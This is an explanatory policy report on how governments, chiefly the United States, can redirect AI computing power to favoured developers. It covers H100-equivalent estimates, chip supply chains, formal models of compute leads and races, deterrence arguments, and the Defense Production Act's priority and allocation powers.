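# How governments steer computing power to AI developers, and what it means for competition between the United States and China

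## Who holds AI computing power and how a government can redirect it

Compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from AI chips, which are processors built to do very large amounts of arithmetic in parallel. Examples include Nvidia's H100 and H200, Google's TPU, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend. A frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the highest current capability, needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, along with buildings to house them and electricity to run them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, leaders at most of the major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get.

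Chips are scarce, so governments now care who gets them. A government can change which of its own companies builds the most capable models by deciding who gets chips, power or land first, and it can try to slow another country's companies by withholding chips. The United States restricts sales of AI chips to China, and both countries have ways to favour one domestic developer over another. The effect of these measures depends first on who has computing power now, and working that out takes more than counting chips.

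### Training, inference and the H100-equivalent

To train a model, a developer feeds data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, often for weeks, on many thousands of chips working in step. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and the compute it needs grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates from reported figures that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Most of the 2024 research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. The same chips can often do both training and inference, so a developer that gains capacity to serve customers can also use it for more research.

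Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert every stock of chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated processing speed. The formula in Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) is short:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

An 8-bit operation is one multiplication or addition on numbers stored in eight binary digits, a precision now common in AI work. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion of these operations a second. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times that figure and Amazon's Trainium2 at about 0.66 times.

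Colossus 1 is a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates that it holds 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer B200s. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, and each B200 counts for about 2.5 H100s, so the 230,000 chips come to 276,000 H100 equivalents (H100e).

The unit leaves out memory, networking and software. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although its memory is larger and faster. Memory matters because a chip running a large model spends much of its time waiting for data to arrive. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, processing speed has doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth have doubled about every four, so a comparison of rated speeds misses the part of the machine that has improved more slowly. Networking matters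 because chips that train one model together must exchange results constantly, and slow links leave fast chips idle. Software matters too, because a chip approaches its rated speed only when mature tools translate the model into instructions for it, and a developer that changes chips has to redo some of that work.

The size of the resulting error depends on the question. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports a newer index, from November 2026, that takes memory and communication between chips into account. On that index, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while rated 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. For Chinese chips, H100e may err the other way and overstate what they can do. Huawei's Ascend 910B had a third of the H100's computational performance at a third of the price, but Epoch AI warns that this comparison ignores how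 well each chip moves data. H100e is a fair first measure of who has more computing power, but a poor guide to small differences or to what a particular stock of chips can do.

### Owners and users

Most of the world's AI compute belongs to hyperscalers, the largest data-centre companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimated that five American ones (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though the data do not cover every owner. Google alone holds the equivalent of about five million Nvidia H100 chips, close to a quarter of the world total, and its own TPU chips account for almost four million of that. Chinese companies together own just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad.

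OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, barely appear among the owners, because they rent nearly all their compute. Hyperscalers use their chips in several ways at once: they rent them to outside customers, supply their own AI laboratories and run products such as advertising and recommendation systems. A table of owners therefore says little about how much any developer can use. Epoch AI published separate estimates of use in September 2026:

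| Developer | Compute in use, end of 2025 (H100e, median) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

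These estimates are not equally reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gives a similar result of 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate is weaker because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. That is roughly three quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42 per cent of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a late surge in building could explain the difference, but the memo's figure may also be wrong, since it comes from a competitor. The DeepMind estimate depends on how Google divides its chips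 between the laboratory and everything else, and its range is too wide to establish whether DeepMind or OpenAI had more.

Comparisons of computing power depend heavily on whether they count what a company owns or what it uses. The best-supplied American company has about five million H100e when measured by ownership (Google) and about 1.7 million when measured by use (OpenAI). A ratio between an American and a Chinese developer changes by the same factor of nearly three if only one side's figure switches from one measure to the other.

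Much of the world's AI compute also lies outside the frontier developers. The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. If installation takes one quarter, perhaps 16 million of these were running, and the five developers used under two fifths of them. If it takes two quarters, 12 million were running, and the five used about half. The rest serves smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generation, biology and other uses. A favoured developer could in principle draw on this compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic are already paying to do so. If the two together had a fifth of the world's compute and grew it a third faster than the total, their share would double in two and a half years. After that, each could expand only as fast as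 factories make new chips, unless it took compute from the other.

Colossus 1 shows how quickly computing power can pass to a company that does not own it. Builders began converting a former Electrolux factory in April 2024, and the site reached 276,000 H100e fifteen months later. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the site's capacity, more than 300 megawatts, and that it expected access within the month. The chips stayed in Memphis under the same owner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the price of $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI values the deal at up to $15 billion a year, but includes part of the newer Colossus 2. Compared with estimates for the end of 2025, the transfer of 276,000 H100e would cut SpaceXAI's compute in use by 45 per cent and raise Anthropic's by 23 per cent.

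Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user, and the two entries rest on different evidence. Analysts can estimate how much compute a building supports from satellite images of its cooling equipment and substations, but the images do not show whose models are running inside. Epoch AI assumed that Anthropic was using the site by June because the companies had announced it. Its table of large data centres lists Anthropic as the user even in rows dated 2024, when SpaceXAI's predecessor was running the site for itself, so the column records only current users.

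SpaceX appears to have rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a direct rival, because the site was awkward for training SpaceXAI's Grok models. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used* attributes this to the mixture of chip types, and Constantin also cites delays in the links to SpaceX's other data centres. Anthropic wanted capacity for inference, to lift limits on its paying customers, and a mixed site could do that work. The 276,000 H100e were therefore worth more to Anthropic than to SpaceX, a difference that the unit doesn't measure.

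### From the chip factory to the developer

Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most AI chips. The four American companies send nearly all their designs to one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). American controls restrict Huawei's access, so it relies on a separate supply chain. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon wafers with machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can supply. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is fast memory in stacks beside the processor. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging.

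Output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) finds that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory became the limit during 2025. By the second half of that year, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were buying nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Wafers were less of a limit, because the four companies took only about 11 per cent of leading-edge capacity and could outbid phone and computer makers for more.

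Finished chips need a building and a power supply. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and chips without electricity sit in warehouses. Epoch AI's estimate of working capacity at Colossus 1 fell from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e in the autumn of 2025, while builders changed the cooling and a third substation remained unconnected. Some data-centre companies now plan their own power plants. *How AI is powered* (2026), by the advocacy group Better Data Center Project, counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity for such plants. AI data centres worldwide had tens of gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, so the planned total is better read as a sign that companies find it hard to get grid connections than as a forecast.

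The last link in the supply chain is a contract between the company that owns the chips and the developer that uses them. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips at New Carlisle, Indiana, and OpenAI uses Oracle's at Abilene, Texas. These agreements often run for years, so a developer's access to computing power depends on the chips' owner as well as on the chip factories.

### Where a state can act

A government can intervene at nearly every point on this path:

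| Means | Where it acts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Priority or allocation order | Suppliers of chips, components or services | Which customer a supplier serves first, or how it divides a scarce good |
| Money | Factories, data centres, developers | Who can afford to build, buy or rent |
| Land and power | The data-centre site | Who gets a site, a permit or a grid connection, and how soon |
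| Purchase approval | A domestic company's order for chips | Which chips that company may buy, and from whom |
| Export licence | A sale across the border | Which foreign buyer receives chips, memory or machines |

In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government give certain orders priority. These orders work fastest when stock already exists, but while memory is short they don't increase the total supply, so delivering earlier to one developer delays another. Money can pay for new factories, but these take years to build, and until they open a subsidy mostly helps its recipient outbid other buyers. Providing land and power helps most where chips sit idle for lack of electricity. A government can command suppliers only within its own jurisdiction, and the main choke points for chips are in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where Washington and Beijing have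 to bargain or use their hold over technology and markets.

A government that could decide who rents a data centre could also supply a developer without building anything. This could take only weeks, as it did when SpaceX supplied a developer by private agreement. The developer would still need software and methods that suit the chips it received.

Export controls forbid companies to send specified goods or technology to specified countries or buyers without government permission. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules, which have covered advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022. To make a controlled sale, a company must apply for an export licence, which BIS can refuse or grant, with or without conditions.

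No single kind of evidence can settle whether such measures alter the competition between the United States and China. Formal models can show when a lead in compute would make two rivals race harder or hold back, given assumptions about how they behave, but the actual size of the lead has to come from other sources. Statutes set out what officials may order. Cases in the two countries show what officials have done for particular developers, but seldom how those developers would have fared without help. Licence records show what Washington permitted, which may differ from what arrived. Estimates of chip stocks give the ratio between the two countries, with wide margins of error, and state whether they count chips by ownership, location or use. Comparisons of American and Chinese models test whether that ratio is reflected in the models' capabilities. Scenarios and exercises explore how leaders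 might respond to the ratio, and their value depends on their designers' assumptions.

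## What formal reasoning says about compute ratios

A country with seven times its rival's compute is ahead, but the ratio alone doesn't show by how long. If neither stock grew, the smaller would never match the larger. At recent growth rates, the smaller stock reaches the larger one's current size in one to three years, and better training methods shorten the lag.

### From a ratio to a delay

Suppose that one country has R times as much compute as another, and that both stocks grow by the same factor, g, every year. After t years the follower has gᵗ times what it started with. It reaches the leader's present level when gᵗ equals R, and solving for t gives

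delay in years = ln R ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. By then the leader has moved on, so the follower has not caught up. It stands where the leader stood that many years before, and it stays that far behind as long as both keep growing at the same rate.

Customs records give one value for R. According to Epoch AI, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself, so R is 7.2. For g, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used data on about 500 large systems and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. With g at 2.5, the delay is 1.97 ÷ 0.92, or about 2.2 years. If g is 5, Epoch AI's figure for the yearly growth in training compute of frontier language models since 2020, the delay falls to 1.2 years.

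A given lead therefore amounts to less time when everyone is growing quickly. Since R compares stocks of chips, the growth of chip stocks is a better rate to use with it than the growth of training runs. Training runs can grow faster than the stock for a while, because a developer can train for longer or put more of its chips on one run, but it cannot keep increasing either one indefinitely.

The logarithm also limits how much a change in the ratio affects the delay. Each doubling of R adds one doubling time to the delay, or about nine months when g is 2.5. If China halved the ratio to 3.6, the delay would fall from 2.2 years to 1.4. If an export licence moved one percentage point of world compute from American to Chinese buyers, the ratio would fall from 72:10 to 71:11 and the delay would shrink by about six weeks.

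Unequal growth increases the delay slowly. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year and Chinese compute only doubles, the delay starts at 2.8 years and lengthens by about four months every year.

### Adding gains in efficiency

Developers also learn to reach the same performance with less compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor e each year, the follower's effective compute grows by g × e, and the formula becomes

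delay in years = ln R ÷ (ln g + ln e)

With g at 2.5 and e at 3, the delay is about one year. The table applies both formulas to a ratio of 7.2. Its middle row uses Epoch AI's estimate of growth in all available AI compute.

| Measure of growth | g | Delay from compute alone | Delay with e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5 | 2.2 years | 1.0 year |
| All available AI compute, since 2022 | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 0.9 years |
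| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5 | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |

The value of 3 for e is a round number within a wide range. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, cite an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. They also cite a criticism that the total may be ten times too high, which would reduce the yearly figure to 2. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability and estimated faster gains than earlier work had. Changing e from 3 to 2 lengthens the one-year delay to only 1.2 years.

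It matters more whether both sides have the same e. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) formally models what happens when they do. In the model, performance depends on how much a developer spends on compute and how efficiently hardware and algorithms turn that money into results. Better efficiency has an "access effect", which lets a smaller developer reach a level that only the largest could afford before, and a "performance effect", which lets the largest go further. Old capabilities therefore spread while the biggest spenders keep discovering new ones, which is the same pattern that the delay formula describes.

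The model assumes that everyone shares in the improvements, but the paper questions this. OpenAI published the architecture and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023. Companies that design their own chips also get them earlier and at lower cost. If the leader's methods improved threefold a year and the follower's twofold, with g at 2.5 for both, the follower's delay would start at 1.2 years and grow by three months each year.

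Scale itself may be another source of inequality. Gundlach and colleagues trained small language models of two designs: the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. For the largest training runs of 2017, the researchers extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold. Such an improvement gives a larger gain to developers with more compute. However, the experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters, and the effect builds up over compute differences of a thousandfold or more. A sevenfold difference between two frontier developers should produce a much smaller effect.

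### Where the formula breaks down

Instead of training a model itself, a follower can download one whose developer has released the parameters (the internal numbers that training produces), or it can steal the parameters. Pilz and colleagues list both as ways around the cost of compute, and either can cut the delay for that one model to almost nothing. A performance ceiling also lets the follower narrow the gap, because further compute adds little once the leader's system does a task about as well as anyone needs.

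Constant growth is a strong assumption too. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A shortage of electricity could slow growth further. The supercomputer study projects that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, more than any existing industrial site, and its authors expect power to be the main constraint. Computation per watt in leading systems improved 1.34-fold a year. If both countries ran out of new power and could grow only at that rate, a ratio of 7.2 would mean a delay of almost seven years. The first country to find new power could grow faster, so new grid connections could matter more than additional chips.

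All of this assumes that compute drives capability. Belfield (2024) makes this assumption explicit in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* and names three developments, any of which would undermine it: larger training runs that stop yielding reliable gains, big improvements in algorithms, or better ways to train across scattered sites. The formula cannot test the assumption because it converts a quantity of compute into time without measuring any model's capability.

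It also covers only the ability to train a model of a given level. A Chinese developer might match today's best American model in a year, but China would still have about a seventh as many chips as the United States for running copies of it. Where a country gains from running very many AI systems, the full ratio of 7.2 still matters, however short the delay.

### The country and its leading project

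Frontier models come from particular developers, and no developer has a whole country's chips. If a is the leading American developer's share of American compute and b the leading Chinese developer's share of Chinese compute, then

leading-project ratio = R × a ÷ b

If a is 15 per cent and b is 60 per cent, the American leader has 10.8 (15 per cent of 72) and the Chinese leader has 6 (60 per cent of 10), a ratio of 1.8 to 1. At a g of 2.5, that ratio amounts to a delay of about eight months, or about three and a half months if efficiency also improves by a factor of 3 a year.

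Both shares are illustrative. The American share is plausible, since Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. That would be 14 to 21 per cent of the American total if all of OpenAI's compute were in the United States. No similar evidence supports the Chinese share of 60 per cent, which represents a scenario where China puts most of its chips behind one project.

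Even if the leading Chinese developer had every chip in China, it would have slightly less computing power than the leading American developer, 10 units against 10.8. Washington could also concentrate chips. If the leading American developer doubled its share of American chips to 30 per cent, it would have 3.6 times as much computing power as a Chinese developer with 60 per cent of China's. The country with more chips spread over more companies has more room to concentrate them.

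The ratio doesn't count what is lost when chips move to the leader from developers who would have tried other methods or served other customers. Chips of several makes in a dozen places also don't add up to one large machine, as SpaceX found with the mixed hardware at Colossus 1. A leading-project ratio based on pooled chips is therefore an upper limit on what the pooling side gains.

### Moving chips and adding chips

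A government that wants to help a favoured developer can redirect chips that exist or are about to exist, or it can pay for more to be made. In an invented example, two American developers, A and B, each run 100 units of compute. Factories will finish 40 more units this quarter, and each developer expects to get half. At the end of the quarter, the leading Chinese developer will have 60 units and China as a whole will have 80.

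| Policy | A | B | American total | A against the Chinese leader | National ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Priority order for A | 140 | 100 | 240 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Subsidy for A, memory or packaging short | 140 | 100 | 240 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Subsidy for A, power short | 120 | 120 | 240 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Subsidy for A, nothing short | 140 | 120 | 260 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

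The priority order sends all 40 new units to A. An order that transferred 20 of B's running units to A would have the same result. In both cases A gains 20 units, B loses 20, and the order adds nothing to the country's total. If g is 2.5, A's lead over the Chinese developer grows by about two months.

The subsidy pays for 20 extra units. If the factories cannot get more memory, A uses the money to outbid B, and the outcome is the same as under the priority order, except that the chip makers collect a higher price. If A has no spare electricity, its extra chips sit in a warehouse and nobody's working compute changes. The subsidy raises the national total only when chips, memory, packaging and power are all available.

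Recent conditions look more like the shortage rows. Packaging and memory limited production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Public money for more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, would therefore have produced no additional AI chips that year. Epoch AI also reported that by May 2026 an hour on an AI chip cost about 30 per cent more to rent than at the start of the year, which suggests that buyers were competing for a supply that could not expand quickly.

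### Races between unequal rivals

A lead may also change how developers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can gain speed by neglecting safety.

Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − h, where h is enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when h is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when h is 1.

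When all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best leads the second by Δ, the second team can overtake a leader with precautions s only by cutting its own to just below s − Δ, which then becomes its chance of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s(1 − h). Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s − Δ is no more than s(1 − h), or s ≤ Δ/h. The leader therefore sets its precautions at Δ/h, or at 1 if the lead is larger than the enmity h. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent when h is 1 and 40 per cent when h is 0.5.

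A large lead makes the race safer in this model because the leader can be careful and still win. Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, and so does giving teams more information about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and h = 1, the chance of disaster is one half if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and two thirds if every team knows them all. Better public estimates of each country's compute might therefore do harm if real developers resembled the teams in the model.

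Applying the result to the United States and China requires knowing which developer is second, because the lead that matters is the lead over the runner-up. An American developer's best-supplied rival may well be American, since the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap. In that case, a priority order at B's expense would widen the gap that governs A's behaviour, even if China's position stayed the same.

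The bigger obstacle is that Δ measures a lead in capability, not compute. Suppose that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that Δ = k × ln R, where R is the compute ratio and k is a constant. If k is 0.5 and h is 1, a ratio of 7.2 gives precautions of 0.99, which is almost complete safety, and a ratio of 1.8 gives 0.29. If k is 0.1, the same ratios give 0.20 and 0.06, and both races are reckless. The model does not set k, so it cannot show whether the present American lead is large enough to be reassuring.

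Armstrong and colleagues describe their model as simple and mention refinements, such as making teams uncertain about their rivals and letting enmity vary between pairs of teams. Participants in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion, raised a more basic objection. A team may need some safety for its system to work at all, in which case precautions partly contribute to capability and teams are less tempted to drop them. One participant also proposed adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator could set a minimum for s, but only for the teams it governs, and a minimum for American teams alone would help a Chinese runner-up.

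### Deterrence and the danger of a large lead

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about large leads. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the AI. If it lost control, its rivals would be in danger too. Both outcomes threaten the rivals' survival, so they will act if one state starts to pull far ahead.

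Rivals also have the means to act. Hendrycks and colleagues describe options that escalate from espionage to covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, physical strikes, and wider hostilities. Defence is much harder. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still reach it. A state considering a bid for a monopoly should therefore expect others to disable its project, and this should deter it from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

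They apply the argument to the steering of compute. They criticise a proposal to use the Defense Production Act to channel AI chips into a single American project in the desert, with the stated goal of building superintelligence. China could see the site by satellite and would have reason to attack before the project finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer no equation, but their reasoning implies one. A rival attacks when

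q × p × V > K

where p is the chance that the leader's project will give it a decisive advantage, V is the rival's loss if that happens, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent it, and K is the cost of sabotage, including retaliation. Say that V is 100, K is 10 and q is one half. The rival holds back while p is below 20 per cent and attacks above it. A bigger compute lead raises p. Gathering the chips in one visible place raises q too, so consolidation can provoke an attack even if the national ratio does not move.

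The lead a rival expects alarms it more than the lead it sees today. The paper considers a case in which AI systems take over AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year. A follower that began one year behind would end that year about ten years behind at its own pace, and no delay formula that assumes constant growth would have predicted this. By this argument, a small lead is not safe either, because officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of their own systems. The race model describes much the same pressure.

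Critics dispute that the standoff would be stable. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay posted on LessWrong, argues that mutual sabotage does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing its own conduct alone. It adds that uncertainty about what would trigger an attack makes miscalculation more likely. The inequality illustrates this problem, because each government has to guess the other's values for all four quantities, and the rival will act on its own view of the threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the strategy, but their defence depends on the right stabilising measures. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already suggested several, including agreed escalation ladders and inspections to distinguish threatening projects from ordinary AI services.

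The need for such measures counts against the paper's stronger claim that deterrence is already the default. Nuclear powers could observe a launch or a test, but a data centre training a dangerous system may look the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. There is also no compute ratio that marks the point at which a lead becomes intolerable.

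## What the Defense Production Act allows

In the invented example of developers A and B, a priority order gave A chips that B had expected. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* provides a real legal basis for such an order. It gave the president power to put defence orders ahead of others, share out scarce goods and pay for new production. The U.S. Congress passed it during the Korean War and has extended it many times since. Three of the original seven titles survive. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III covers finance, and Title VII contains definitions, rules on voluntary agreements and information, and the expiry date. Title II, which let the government requisition and condemn property, ended in 1953. The government can therefore use the Act to direct how a data centre's owner serves its customers, but can no longer use it to take the building.

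### Priorities and allocations

Section 101(a) of the Act (50 U.S.C. 4511) gives the president its main powers to compel companies. He may require them to put contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all others, and he may require any company capable of the work to accept such a contract. He may also allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he considers necessary for the same purpose.

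A priority order applies to a contract and can move the buyer ahead of the supplier's other customers. An allocation order doesn't require a particular purchase. It lets the government decide how a supplier divides its output, including by reserving part of it or sending it to a chosen recipient. During the Korean War, officials used allocations to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that priority orders are routine in defence procurement, including purchases of software and computing services. Allocation orders are much rarer. Rozenshtein cites former military appeals judge James Baker's finding that governments have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

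Section 101(b) requires the president to make two findings before he uses these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting normal distribution enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for using Title I at all, but the statute's wording is narrower. An order that moves one shipment forward probably doesn't control general distribution, while a plan to divide all of Nvidia's output among American developers probably would. The condition also refers only to materials, so it fits chips better than rented cloud capacity.

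Section 101(c) separately lets the president prioritise or allocate equipment, materials and services to "maximize domestic energy supplies". To issue such an order, he must find that they are scarce, critical and essential for producing or conserving energy or for building energy facilities, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without it. The power could move a transformer or a gas turbine up a manufacturer's queue, including one for a power plant that supplies a data centre, but it doesn't cover the data centre's chips.

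Section 102 forbids anyone to accumulate designated scarce materials beyond reasonable business needs, or to hoard them for resale above the market price. If the president designated AI chips as scarce, a developer that already had more chips than it could power might have to justify buying more. Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a chip company, but the prospect of a criminal conviction is serious. The Act does not authorise price controls unless Congress approves them separately.

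In the Act's statement of policy, Congress asked the government to encourage companies to spread industrial facilities across the country, so that an enemy could not destroy too much of the nation's capacity by attacking one area. A single giant AI project would instead gather chips in one place, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect such a site to attract sabotage.

### Money, agreements and information

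Title III lets the government pay for capacity that the market does not supply. Section 301 covers loan guarantees, section 302 covers loans, and section 303 covers purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. Under a purchase commitment, the government promises to buy future output so that a manufacturer can risk building a factory.

The conditions make Title III a better fit for struggling suppliers than for rich AI developers. Outside a declared national emergency, the president can approve a loan guarantee only if the applicant cannot get credit on reasonable terms, the guarantee is the most practical way to meet the need, and the applicant looks able to repay. A developer that raises billions from investors would have trouble showing that it cannot get credit. A small maker of chip-packaging equipment might meet all three conditions. Congress also asked for a strong preference for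 small suppliers.

According to the Congressional Research Service, section 303 spending of more than $50 million on one industrial shortfall also requires an act of Congress, though the president can waive some of the section's requirements. The special fund that pays for Title III may carry over no more than $750 million of uncommitted money from year to year, enough to cover 18 days of Anthropic's reported rent for Colossus 1.

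Congress could provide much more. It has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for the Act since fiscal year 2020, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027. The request includes $6.8 billion for critical chemicals, $6.4 billion for strategic materials and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions. The $30.4 billion would pay the rent on Colossus 1 for about two years.

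Title VII lets the government require companies to supply information about their production and capacity. It also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements, which, according to The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act*, allow companies to coordinate in ways that might otherwise break antitrust or contract law. Several American developers could use such an agreement to pool computing power for a defence project. No company would have to join, so the government would need to offer something in return.

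### What is in force in December 2026

Most of the Act is temporary and, as of early December 2026, is due to expire within days. The last long extension ran to 30 September. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill, H.R. 6500, replaced that date with 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The president signed the bill on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

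The expiry clause, section 717(a), does not reach every power:

| Power | Early December 2026 | If Congress lets the Act lapse on 11 December |
|---|---|---|
| Priority and allocation orders for national defence, section 101(a) | In force | Ends |
| Priority and allocation orders for energy supply, section 101(c) | In force | Continues |
| Loans, guarantees, purchases and subsidies, Title III | In force | Ends for new awards |
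| Power to demand information, section 705 | In force | Ends |
| Protection from liability for companies that obey an order, section 707 | In force | Continues |
| Voluntary agreements, section 708 | In force | Continues |

A separate provision that Congress wrote in 1975 keeps the energy power in force when the rest of the Act expires. After a lapse, a president could still prioritize a power plant's turbine order but could no longer use section 101(a) to prioritize a shipment of chips.

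Congress has let the Act's deadline coincide with the one for government funding. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026), a lawyers' briefing on the year-end session, expects either a broad spending package or another short extension, perhaps into January or March 2027, and does not rule out a partial shutdown. H.R. 7688, the bill that the Congressional Research Service analysed, would extend the expiring powers for longer, to 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but it still had no Senate companion in August.

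The bill would also narrow Title I by letting the president issue priority orders only to deal with a declared natural disaster, a public health emergency or a national emergency he had declared. This might not limit presidents much, since they declare national emergencies themselves and President Trump has already declared one over energy. But an order for AI chips would still have to address the emergency he had declared.

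### Sending one shipment to one developer

Suppose Nvidia is about to deliver 50,000 AI chips to a cloud company, and the government wants a developer, D, to get them first. Executive Order 13603 delegates the president's Title I powers to several departments, and the Commerce Department holds them for industrial goods such as chips. Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, runs the regulation on priority orders, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (15 CFR part 700).

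Under the executive order, the secretary of defense, energy or homeland security must first determine in writing that a programme is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence covers military and energy production, space, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but doesn't list helping an American company to beat a Chinese one. Officials would therefore probably tie the chips to military work, such as a contract for D to train and run a model for the armed forces.

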